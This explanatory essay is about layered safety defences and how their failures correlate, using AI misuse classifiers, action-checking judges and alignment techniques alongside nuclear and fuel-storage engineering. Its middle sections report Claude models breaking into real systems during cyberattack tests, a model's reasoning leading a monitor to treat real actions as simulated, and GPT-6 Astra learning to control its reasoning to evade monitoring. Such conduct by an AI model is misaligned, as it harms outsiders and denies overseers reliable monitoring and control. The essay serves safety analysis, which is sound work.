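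One remedy is to give the first stage an easier task. The security company NeuralTrust describes an OpenAI monitor in which a fast classifier flags conversations about cybersecurity or biology, and a second model then decides whether the answer breaks the rules. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising harmful intent, so the first stage can probably miss far fewer dangerous conversations. But a dangerous biology conversation that it fails to flag will never reach the second model.

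In 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access, looking for tests in which a model had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic later explained that its automated search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. Staff found the missing set only while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage checked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for a Claude model to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Its first stage was far broader than the earlier scan's, but the model still reviewed only the transcripts that stage had flagged.

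### When flags outnumber reviewers

Flagging more conversations reduces the misses at the first stage, but somebody has to review the flags. Suppose a team can review 1,000 flags a day and normally receives 1,000. If the number rises tenfold, the team can cover only a tenth of them. If it picks them at random and nobody acts on the rest, then:

share stopped = 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.95 = 8.6%

The defence now misses 91% of misuse, although the classifier and the reviewers are as accurate as before. The second layer has run out of capacity, like the one facing a thousand attackers.

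A wave of attacks or an improvement to the classifier could cause such a rise in flags. Suppose engineers make the classifier sensitive enough to flag 99% of misuse instead of 90%, and it then produces ten times as many flags, with nearly all the new ones false alarms. With the same team of reviewers, the share of misuse stopped falls from 85.5% to 9.4%. An engineer who measured only the classifier would see its miss rate fall from 10% to 1%.

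Reviewing the most suspicious cases first would help. If the top 1,000 flags contain half of the flagged misuse, the defence stops about 43% of misuse. But the ranking usually comes from the same classifier, so the flagged cases with the lowest scores will wait longest for review, including any misuse that it scored too low.

Another option is to act on the flags automatically. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 block requests without waiting for a person, and the company deliberately set them to block many that are probably harmless. In June 2026, after outside researchers reported a way around the safeguards, the company added a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also interrupts more routine programming work, and the blocked requests go to a less capable model. Automatic blocking prevents a backlog of flags, but setting the classifiers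 this broadly disrupts more legitimate requests.

Human review has other limits. Bengio and colleagues point out that decisions in chat applications with millions of users often happen too quickly for a person to be involved, and that people tend to trust automated systems more than they should.

### Safeguards tested together

AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, can delete a company's database in one step, so some companies check each action before it runs. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested such checks on 560 actions that they should have blocked and measured how often the checks failed together. One check applied 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action, and the others were language models acting as judges.

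| Pair of checks | Both miss, by the product rule | Both miss, as measured |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges that each miss 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| The rules, which miss 13.4%, and a judge that misses 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The result for the two judges fits the other evidence that language models make similar mistakes. The rules do not use any model's output, and their failures were close to independent of the judges'. But the rules' developers had tuned or corrected them using many of these cases. On the cases from a field the rules were not written for, they missed 53%. On a further set of cases from a third party, every check missed most of the dangerous actions, and the failures in pairs that included the rules were only about midway between independence and complete overlap.

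Yang also found that a check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the other checks. An extra pack of rules for cloud computing cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth, but it caught nothing that a panel of three judges would have missed.

The checks could also refer an action to a human instead of allowing or blocking it. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether a referral counted as a catch or a miss. The right choice depends on whether a reviewer is available, so a company whose reviewers are overloaded should probably count many referrals as misses.

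Nobody in this test was trying to defeat the checks. An earlier study that Yang cites tested a stack of safeguards against an adversary who adapted to them, and it also found correlated misses.

### Seven training techniques and their shared weaknesses

Developers can also combine several alignment techniques, which are methods of making the model itself behave safely. Dung and Mai examined whether seven of these techniques would fail under the same conditions. They considered seven conditions, which they call failure modes.

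The first is that developers may not use a technique if it is too expensive or reduces performance too much. The second is a very large or sudden jump in the model's capabilities. The third is early deception, in which a model learns to hide its aims before the technique can correct them. The fourth is collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check one another. The fifth is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated areas. The sixth is that judging an answer may be no easier than producing it. The seventh is bad generalisation, in which a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

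| Technique | How it works | Failure modes in Dung and Mai's table |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | People rate the model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | All except cost and collusion |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | Another AI does the rating, following written principles | All except cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | All except cost |
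| Debate | Two AI systems argue and a human picks the winner | All except early deception, with cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal activity linked to ideas such as honesty | Early deception, bad generalisation |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | A human splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger one on the results | Cost, bad generalisation |
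| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost, with capability jumps and collusion unclear |

Dung and Mai based these 49 judgements on published research and each technique's assumptions, without running experiments. For example, RLHF takes its ratings directly from people, so there is no second AI for the model to collude with. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment in models trained with RLHF, so RLHF evidently does not prevent it. Whether those models had also gone through RLAIF is not public, but Dung and Mai judged that RLAIF would fail in the same way because it changes a model by a similar process.

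The cheapest techniques share the most failure modes. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six, and RLHF has five of those six. All three fit easily into companies' existing training methods, which keeps the cost down but also gives them common weaknesses. If a developer used all three together, none of them would avoid any of the five failure modes they share.

Representation engineering and Scientist AI share no failure modes in the table. Debate and representation engineering share only bad generalisation, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them because the cost would probably be moderate. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice. Scientist AI would require a new approach to training and would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. If companies refuse to build it for that reason, it will provide no protection.

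Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one that tends to fail when the others do. Suppose the existing layers all fail together 1 time in 100. Adding a technique that fails 5% of the time overall, but 80% of the time when the others have failed, reduces the rate of total failure to 0.8 in 100. Adding one that fails 20% of the time regardless of the others reduces it to 0.2 in 100.

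The table cannot supply numbers like these. Dung and Mai count something as a technique's failure mode if it gives the technique a "non-negligible chance" of failing, which covers a wide range of probabilities. Suppose two techniques are vulnerable to a condition that arises 10% of the time. If each then has a 20% chance of failing, independently of the other, the condition defeats both 0.4% of the time. If each has a 90% chance, it defeats both 8.1% of the time, but the table's entries would be the same in either case.

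Some of the table's entries are also doubtful. Dung and Mai mark iterated distillation and amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They call a capability jump a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text, but mark it as unclear in the table. They describe the whole analysis as exploratory and expect later evidence to change it. Experiments could settle some entries, such as whether RLAIF prevents emergent misalignment, but others concern models that nobody has built.

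The analysis also leaves out monitoring, safety tests and other controls on a finished model. Dung and Mai consider these controls promising additions because they work so differently from the seven techniques. For a developer who already uses RLHF, a good monitor may therefore be a better second layer than another training method.

### Isolation and restraint in Anthropic's tests

Developers test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks by giving it practice targets on a network that is supposed to be cut off from the internet. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during such tests. The instructions told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected because of a configuration error in test environments built by an outside partner.

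The classifiers that protect Anthropic's public models were switched off, as is standard in these tests, because a cyberattack exercise triggers them constantly. That left two main layers of defence: network isolation and the model's own restraint.

Anthropic describes a configuration error that exposed a second failure, in the model's behaviour, which its tests before release had not found. One interpretation, which goes beyond Anthropic's account, is that the second layer, the model's restraint, depended on the first, the isolation of the test. The test asks the model to attack, so its restraint can protect outsiders only if it recognises which targets are real. But the model was told that it had no internet access, and this became false when the isolation failed, just when its restraint was needed. Similarly, an employee who takes a missing warning banner as a sign of safety is misled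 when the filter is off.

This interpretation fits some of the incidents better than others. An internal research model checked whether the internet it had reached was real, wrongly decided it was a replica, and stopped its attack as soon as it recognised the mistake. When Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on, so the good outcome may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it could reach the company from the exercise network. If the isolation had worked, anything the model could reach would have been part of the exercise.

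The case of Claude Mythos 5 is the hardest to explain by false instructions alone. The model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic said the incidents seemed closer to operational failures, in which models mistook real targets for simulated ones. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue the task. Better isolation would have prevented the harm, in Anthropic's view, but would also have left this weakness undiscovered.

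A designer would want to know how often the model's restraint fails once the isolation has failed. Anthropic tried to simulate the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably too high, because the software running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour.

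A deeper problem is that such tests cannot reproduce the mistake that mattered in the incidents, which was treating a real environment as fake. The newer models took harmful actions only when they had stated that the environment was fake, and in these simulated tests they were right. Anthropic cannot safely run a model on real systems to see what it does.

### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

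Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, built to stop a model from leaving its test environment, reliably caught this behaviour. Another new monitor, which reviews records afterwards, including the model's written reasoning, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic gave it only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%.

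The monitor had therefore adopted the model's mistake. But hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not solve the problem. In the incident with the internal research model, the same monitor flagged the harm only because the model had noted it in its reasoning. Together, a monitor that saw the reasoning and one that did not would probably have caught all three incidents.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but was better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. The change of model therefore strengthened one layer, the model's own compliance with restrictions, while weakening another, the monitoring of its reasoning.

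This can make monitoring results hard to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model misbehaves 1,000 times and a monitor catches 80% of cases, giving 800 flags. A newer model with 400 flags might have misbehaved 500 times under an equally good monitor, leaving 100 cases undetected, or 1,000 times under a monitor that now catches only 40%, leaving 600 undetected. OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better behaved, which favours the explanation that it misbehaved less often. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which researchers had asked for evasion.

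## Testing and sizing the second layer

Engineers often test the layers of a defence one at a time, because that is cheaper than testing them together. Suppose the tests show that each of two layers fails 5% of the time. The chance that both fail could then be anything from 0, if they never fail on the same occasion, to 5%, if they always fail together. The product rule gives 0.25%, which is near the bottom of that range.

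### What separate tests can show

For layers with failure probabilities p₁ and p₂, the range is:

max(p₁ + p₂ − 1, 0) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. The upper bound holds because two layers can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails. The lower bound is zero unless the two failure probabilities add up to more than 100%, in which case the layers must sometimes fail together.

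Testing each layer more carefully would give more precise values for p₁ and p₂ but would not narrow the range between the bounds. A buyer who has only the separate results can be sure that the two layers together fail no more than 5% of the time, which either layer would achieve alone.

To narrow the range, the buyer needs to know something about the dependence between the layers. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, start from a formula that uses the correlation ρ between the two failures:

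P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With two layers that each fail 5% of the time, it gives:

| Correlation (ρ) | Both fail | Second fails, given that the first has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 14.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 33.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

If the buyer can say only that ρ lies between 0 and 0.3, the chance that both layers fail is between 0.25% and 1.7%. That is still a wide range, but much narrower than 0 to 5%.

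A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for some AI systems. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, measured errors in a pipeline where one stage classifies network traffic and the next identifies the type of attack. Across six language models and two datasets, the average correlation between the stages' errors was 0.30, though for one kind of attack it was close to zero. Using different models for the two stages did not explain it away, and Li attributes the correlation to cases that are hard at both stages. (The pipeline isn't itself a layered defence, because it goes wrong if either stage does.)

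Correlations are easy to misread when the layers' failure rates differ. If one layer fails 10% of the time and the other 0.1%, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.095. At that value, the better layer fails only when the weaker one also fails, so the weaker layer adds no protection. Someone who saw a correlation of 0.095 might well think the layers were nearly independent.

With three layers, even complete data on every pair does not determine how often all three fail together. Li proves this for pipelines of three or more stages. Suppose each layer fails 10% of the time and each pair fails together exactly 1% of the time, as the product rule predicts. If the third layer also fails whenever the other two do, all three fail together 1% of the time, but they might also never all fail together. The product rule gives 0.1%. A tester who found every pair independent could therefore underestimate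 how often the whole defence fails by a factor of ten.

### Testing with the first layer off

Testing each layer separately does not measure the conditional failure probability. The most direct way to measure it is to switch the first layer off and send the second layer the full load. In the thousand-attacker example, one such test would show that the second layer can engage only 120 attackers, a limit that tests on ordinary days would never reveal.

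Disabling the first layer from a menu leaves its power supply, network and staff in place, and the second layer may depend on all of them. Cutting the power is a harsher and more informative test. The load should include everything the first layer normally removes, at the rate it would arrive. Staff should not know the date, since people who expect a test will be unusually alert. An office could test its employees fairly safely by sending them harmless imitation frauds that bypass the filter. Engineers can't take down a flood wall to test the pumps behind it, so they have to rely on simulations and tests of smaller parts.

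One test is enough to expose an overload that happens every time. Failures that happen only occasionally take many more. If the second layer's true conditional failure probability were 5%, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be 0.95ⁿ. This drops below 5% at the 59th trial:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

A tester who sees 59 successes in a row can say with 95% confidence that the conditional failure probability is below 5%. If one trial fails, the tester needs 93 trials in total to support the same statement.

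The alternative is to wait for the first layer to fail by itself. If it fails in 5% of attacks, 59 failures will take about 59 ÷ 0.05 = 1,180 attacks.

| To show that the second layer's conditional failure probability is below | Trials with the first layer off, all successful | Attacks to wait for, if the first layer fails in 5% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 580 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,180 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 |
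| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,900 |

At one attack a week, 1,180 attacks would take nearly 23 years, and both layers would probably have changed several times by then. Deliberate tests are about twenty times as fast, and the advantage grows as the first layer becomes more reliable. If the first layer failed in only 1 attack in 1,000, it would take 59,000 attacks to produce 59 failures.

Testers can easily overcount their trials. An exercise with 1,000 attackers may look like 1,000 trials, but the attackers all meet the same staff on the same day in the same weather. If the correlation between any two attackers' outcomes is 0.05, the exercise tells the tester about as much as 20 independent attackers would:

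1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.05) ≈ 20

Ten exercises with 100 attackers each, held on different days, would provide about as much information as 168 independent attackers. But they would not show how the layer performs against 1,000 attackers at once, so a sensible programme would include a few very large tests and many small ones.

Testers can measure how well the second layer handles the hard cases that the first usually misses by running a large set of cases through the first layer and giving the second only the misses. This is easy with emails or computer code, and 1,180 test cases will yield about 59 misses if the first layer misses 5%. Switching the first layer off doesn't show how well the second handles those hard cases, and the two tests can give very different results. Neither test covers a fire or power cut that disables both layers, unless the testers stage one.

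### Uncertainty that both layers share

In practice, failure rates are estimates rather than the known numbers used so far, and the estimates for two layers may be wrong for the same reason. Suppose designers built both layers around the same guess about attackers' skill. Each layer misses 1% of attackers if the guess is right and 19% if it is wrong. As far as anyone knows, the guess is equally likely to be right or wrong. In either case, the layers fail independently of each other.

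Each layer's expected miss rate is 10%, so the product rule predicts that both will miss 1%. The correct figure is:

(0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01) + (0.5 × 0.19 × 0.19) = 0.0181

On average, 1.81% of attackers get past both layers, nearly twice the prediction. The calculation is the same as for the two actors and the tainted food, except that the food varies from night to night, while here the same unknown rate applies to every attack. Out of 10,000 attackers, either 1 or 361 will get past both layers, never the average of 181, and a longer run of attacks won't bring the rate any closer to the average.

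If the two guesses were unrelated, so that one layer could miss 19% while the other missed 1%, the average chance of both layers missing would be exactly 1%. The extra 0.81% comes from the chance that both estimates are wrong together. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues distinguish dependence between the events themselves from dependence between the uncertainties about their probabilities, and show that the second can affect the answer as much as the first.

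Analysts may not notice this problem because they estimated the two rates separately. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) lists separate estimates and separate data sources as common reasons for assuming independence, and warns that the assumption can make a result look more certain than it is. Two teams working in different buildings can each study one layer and still rely on the same intelligence report about the enemy.

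Unlike bad weather, this kind of uncertainty shrinks with testing. If one layer stops 20 realistic attackers in a row, the chance that its true miss rate is 19% falls from 50% to about 2%. The test is also evidence about the other layer. A single miss by the first layer would instead raise the chance of a 19% miss rate from 50% to 95%, and the expected miss rate of the second layer from 10% to 18%. Before relying on the second layer after the first fails, a manager should ask whether the failure is evidence against both.

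### A simple second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which two probabilities can legitimately be multiplied even though the layers' failures may be correlated. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that they were all correct, so the assessors required it to fail no more than 1 time in 1,000. The other system is hard-wired and does much less, so it might have no design faults.

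Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby describe B as "possibly perfect", which means that it may contain no fault that could ever cause a dangerous failure. Instead of asking how often B fails, assessors estimate the probability that it is imperfect. If B is perfect, the reactor shuts down whatever A does. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby make the harshest possible assumption, that B fails every time A does. Both can then fail only if A fails and B is imperfect:

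P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

If A fails 1 time in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the two fail together at most 1 time in 100,000.

The two probabilities can be multiplied because one is the chance that A fails on a demand and the other is the chance that B contains a fault. A demand that is hard for A may well be hard for B, so A's failure can raise the chance that B will fail on that demand. But the difficulty of a demand can't change whether B has a fault, because that was settled before the demand arrived. Assessors therefore don't need the covariance of the two systems' difficulties, which they can rarely measure.

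This approach requires B to meet a very demanding standard. B has to be simple enough to analyse completely. The analysis needs a formal statement of what B must do, good reasons to believe that the statement is right, and preferably a mathematical proof that the finished system satisfies it. If final testing reveals even one fault, B can no longer be claimed to be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby say the designers must then replace it entirely. They consider a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for good software, but acknowledge that assessors have no experience of estimating it.

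Shared uncertainty returns at this point. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the requirements, assessors should also become less confident that B is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that some common fault defeats both systems:

P(both fail) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

One suggested cautious value for C is 1 in 100,000, which brings the total in the example to about 2 in 100,000, half of it from shared doubt. If assessors could put both of the other probabilities at 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. Some British assessors refuse to accept a smaller figure than this for any system, which in effect always allows for whatever they have overlooked.

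Littlewood and Rushby also describe a method that doesn't require choosing C. Suppose assessors are 95% confident that A fails less than 1 time in 10,000, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000. Their doubts of 5% and 10% combine to at most 15%, however they are related, so the assessors can be at least 85% confident that the two systems fail together less than 1 time in 100 million. Littlewood and Rushby quote the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The result is of limited use to engineers who need a single failure probability, because it leaves open how likely the systems are to fail together if either claim is wrong.

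A fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in February 2005 shows why the requirements matter. Two of the aircraft's four engines stopped over Europe, on a flight from Hong Kong to London, while other tanks still held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between tanks, and the one in charge could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could have warned the crew. However, the aircraft's warning computer discarded the device's warnings unless both fuel computers had failed, and it did not detect that they had, so even a flawless device would have made no difference. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check the conditions that keep the whole aircraft safe, such as enough fuel in each engine's tank, and not whether each component follows its own specification.

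Few layers can meet this standard. Someone might prove that a valve controller always closes the valve above a certain level, but nobody could write a complete specification of a fraudulent email, so a spam filter or an AI classifier doesn't count as "possibly perfect" in this sense. Sizewell B's two systems also face the same demand side by side, whereas a second layer in series would have to be perfect under the full load that arrives when the first layer is down. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later relaxed the requirement to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may have faults as long as its chance of failure is tiny.

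A second channel that can shut down a reactor can also do so when no shutdown is needed. Littlewood and Rushby include such false activations in their formula for the total risk. These false activations matter even when dangerous demands are very rare, because they can happen at any time.

### Independence tests in the process industries

Engineers in the process industries can rarely claim that layers are perfectly independent, so they use practical rules to decide which layers' failure probabilities they may multiply. AIChE's *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* defines an independent layer as one that can stop an accident and cannot be impaired by the initiating event or by anything another layer does. In effect, its failure probability must stay the same after something else has gone wrong.

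British guidance became much more detailed after December 2005, when a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot and the vapour exploded. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) sets three requirements for a layer. It must be effective, which means able to detect the danger, decide what to do and act in time without help from another layer. It must be independent of the other layers and of whatever started the accident. It must also be auditable, usually through realistic tests.

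An alarm on a petrol tank fails the first test if there is no one to respond to it and no valve to close. It fails the second if it reads from the gauge whose failure caused the overflow. The guidance applies the same reasoning to people. If an operator's mistake started the accident, the simplest approach is to assume that the same operator will not respond correctly to the alarm.

Suppose a tank's gauge fails dangerously once in 10 years. An analyst claims that an alarm will fail to prevent an overflow 1 time in 10, and that an automatic shut-off with its own sensor will fail 1 time in 100. Multiplying these gives one overflow in 10,000 years. But if the alarm relies on the same gauge, it fails when the gauge does, and the estimate becomes one overflow in 1,000 years. SEPA's *All Measures Necessary* (2016), guidance from British regulators, accepts that a shared sensor is cheaper and needs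 only one opening in the tank, but says that safety-critical systems would typically have separate sensors.

SEPA also gives figures for how a layer's chance of failure depends on how the previous layer failed. A bund is a wall built around a tank to contain leaks. For flammable liquids, SEPA treats a typical modern bund as failing 1 time in 10 after an ordinary tank failure. If the tank bursts and its contents surge outwards, SEPA treats the bund as certain to fail, because about half of the liquid may wash over the top. Drains and basins further out (tertiary containment) also typically fail 1 time in 10, unless the spill is large enough to overwhelm them.

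Per million tanks per year, SEPA's figures imply about 100 major failures. If 5 of those are catastrophic, and the surge overwhelms the outer containment as well, the results are:

| | Ordinary failures | Catastrophic failures | Total | Total by the product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank fails | 95 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Liquid also gets past the bund | 9.5 | 5 | 14.5 | 10 |
| Liquid also gets past the outer containment | 0.95 | 5 | 5.95 | 1 |

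The outer containment cuts spills from ordinary tank failures by a factor of ten but does not reduce spills from catastrophic ones. Catastrophic failures are 5% of tank failures but cause 84% of the spills that get past every layer. The probabilities come from expert judgement, so the totals are rough, but an analyst who applied the 1 in 10 figure to every failure would be wrong by a factor of six, even though the layers share no parts.

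Companies have often applied the rules badly. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined 15 analyses that fuel storage companies had submitted to the British safety regulator. Many did not show that their layers were independent, and often the same level gauge or controller seemed to serve more than one. In 11 of the 15, the two main layers were both alarms that relied on an operator to respond. One company counted a failed gauge as a cause of overflow and then counted the alarms on that gauge as protection. Only one analysis included a test of how much its conclusion depended on its assumptions. Chambers and colleagues did not visit the sites, so some layers may have been more independent than the companies' documents suggested.

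Giving no credit to a layer with a shared part is simple and safe, but *Dependent, independent, and pseudo‐independent protection layers in risk analysis* (2015) points out that this is too pessimistic, because a partly dependent layer still reduces the risk somewhat. The beta factor or a full fault tree can give partial credit, but both take more work and data. A 2016 presentation by HSE, the British regulator, says that layer of protection analysis is poorly suited to complex systems with many dependent failures, and that it is hard to show that an operator's tasks are independent of one another.

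### Four changes to the thousand-attacker defence

Once designers know how the second layer behaves when the first is down, they can compare ways to improve the defence. In the thousand-attacker example, an average of 54.1 attackers get through. The next table shows the effect of four changes, each made separately.

| Change | Getting through when the first layer works | Getting through when it is down | Average |
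|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 892 | 54.1 |
| The second layer stops 99% of those it engages, instead of 90% | 1 | 881 | 45.0 |
| The first layer fails completely 2.5% of the time, instead of 5% | 10 | 892 | 32.1 |
| The second layer can engage all 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 14.5 |
| The defence holds back everything above the second layer's capacity | 10 | 12 | 10.1 |

**A more accurate second layer.** A second layer that stopped 99% of the attackers it engages would look much better in ordinary tests, where only a tenth as many would get through. But the average number getting through would fall by only 17%, because most of that average comes from the days when the second layer never engages 880 of the attackers. A stricter layer will usually also block more legitimate traffic every day, and it may be slower. If the extra checks reduced its capacity from 120 to 80, it would be too small even for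 an ordinary day, and the average would rise to 65.8, worse than making no change.

**A more reliable first layer.** Halving the chance of complete failure removes nearly half of the bad days but makes the remaining ones no better. A spare copy of the first layer could achieve this if slightly less than half of the layer's failures have causes that would also disable the spare. Protecting against software faults may require a different program, which costs more to develop. Ashmore and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment with naval command software that checked each result and, if it was unacceptable, went back and tried alternative code. This dealt with 165 of 222 potential failures, or about 74%, but the software was larger, slower and needed more memory. Confirming such an improvement also takes many attacks, since showing with 95% confidence that complete failures happen less than 2.5%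 of the time requires 119 attacks without one.

**A larger second layer.** With room for all 1,000 attackers, the second layer misses 10% of them whether or not the first layer is working. This is the condition for the product rule, and the average of 14.5 matches the rule's prediction for the original design. Each extra place reduces the average by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 attackers, so about 490 extra places would reduce it as much as halving the first layer's chance of complete failure. A designer can compare the prices of the two. If the extra places are filled by people, they will have little to do on most days and will need regular practice to stay competent.

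Greater accuracy becomes more valuable once the second layer has enough capacity. A second layer that could engage all 1,000 attackers and stop 99% of them would let through 1.45 on average. Buying the accuracy first and the capacity later produces the same final defence, but gives much less protection until the capacity is added.

**Holding back the excess.** When more than 120 attackers arrive, the defence could admit 120 to the second layer and keep the rest waiting outside. Twelve of the 120 get through. This gives the lowest average in the table and may need little more than a counter and a gate. Rogers could have protected its central routers in 2022 with such a limit.

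It works only for demands that can wait, such as emails, payments and requests to an AI model, and not for missiles or floodwater. The average also depends on what happens to the waiting demands. If the defence eventually feeds all 880 through the second layer at a manageable pace, that layer will miss 10% of them, and the average will climb back to 14.5. If they wait until somebody has repaired the first layer and then go through both, the average is about 10.5. It stays at 10.1 only if the defence turns them away for good.

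The main drawback is the delay to legitimate users. Suppose 9,000 genuine emails arrive with the 1,000 frauds, and the filter normally clears the genuine ones so that employees don't have to check them. When the filter is down, nobody can tell which messages are genuine without checking. Enlarging the second layer would therefore be more expensive than it looked, because it would need room for 10,000 messages instead of 1,000. With a limit of 120, the office holds back 9,880 messages, of which about 8,900 are genuine. If this happens on 5% of days, an average of about 445 genuine messages a day are delayed. Staff will be under pressure to raise the limit on the days when it is protecting them.

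The limit should count what arrives at the second layer. If it applies only when the filter reports a fault, it will not apply when the filter fails without reporting one.
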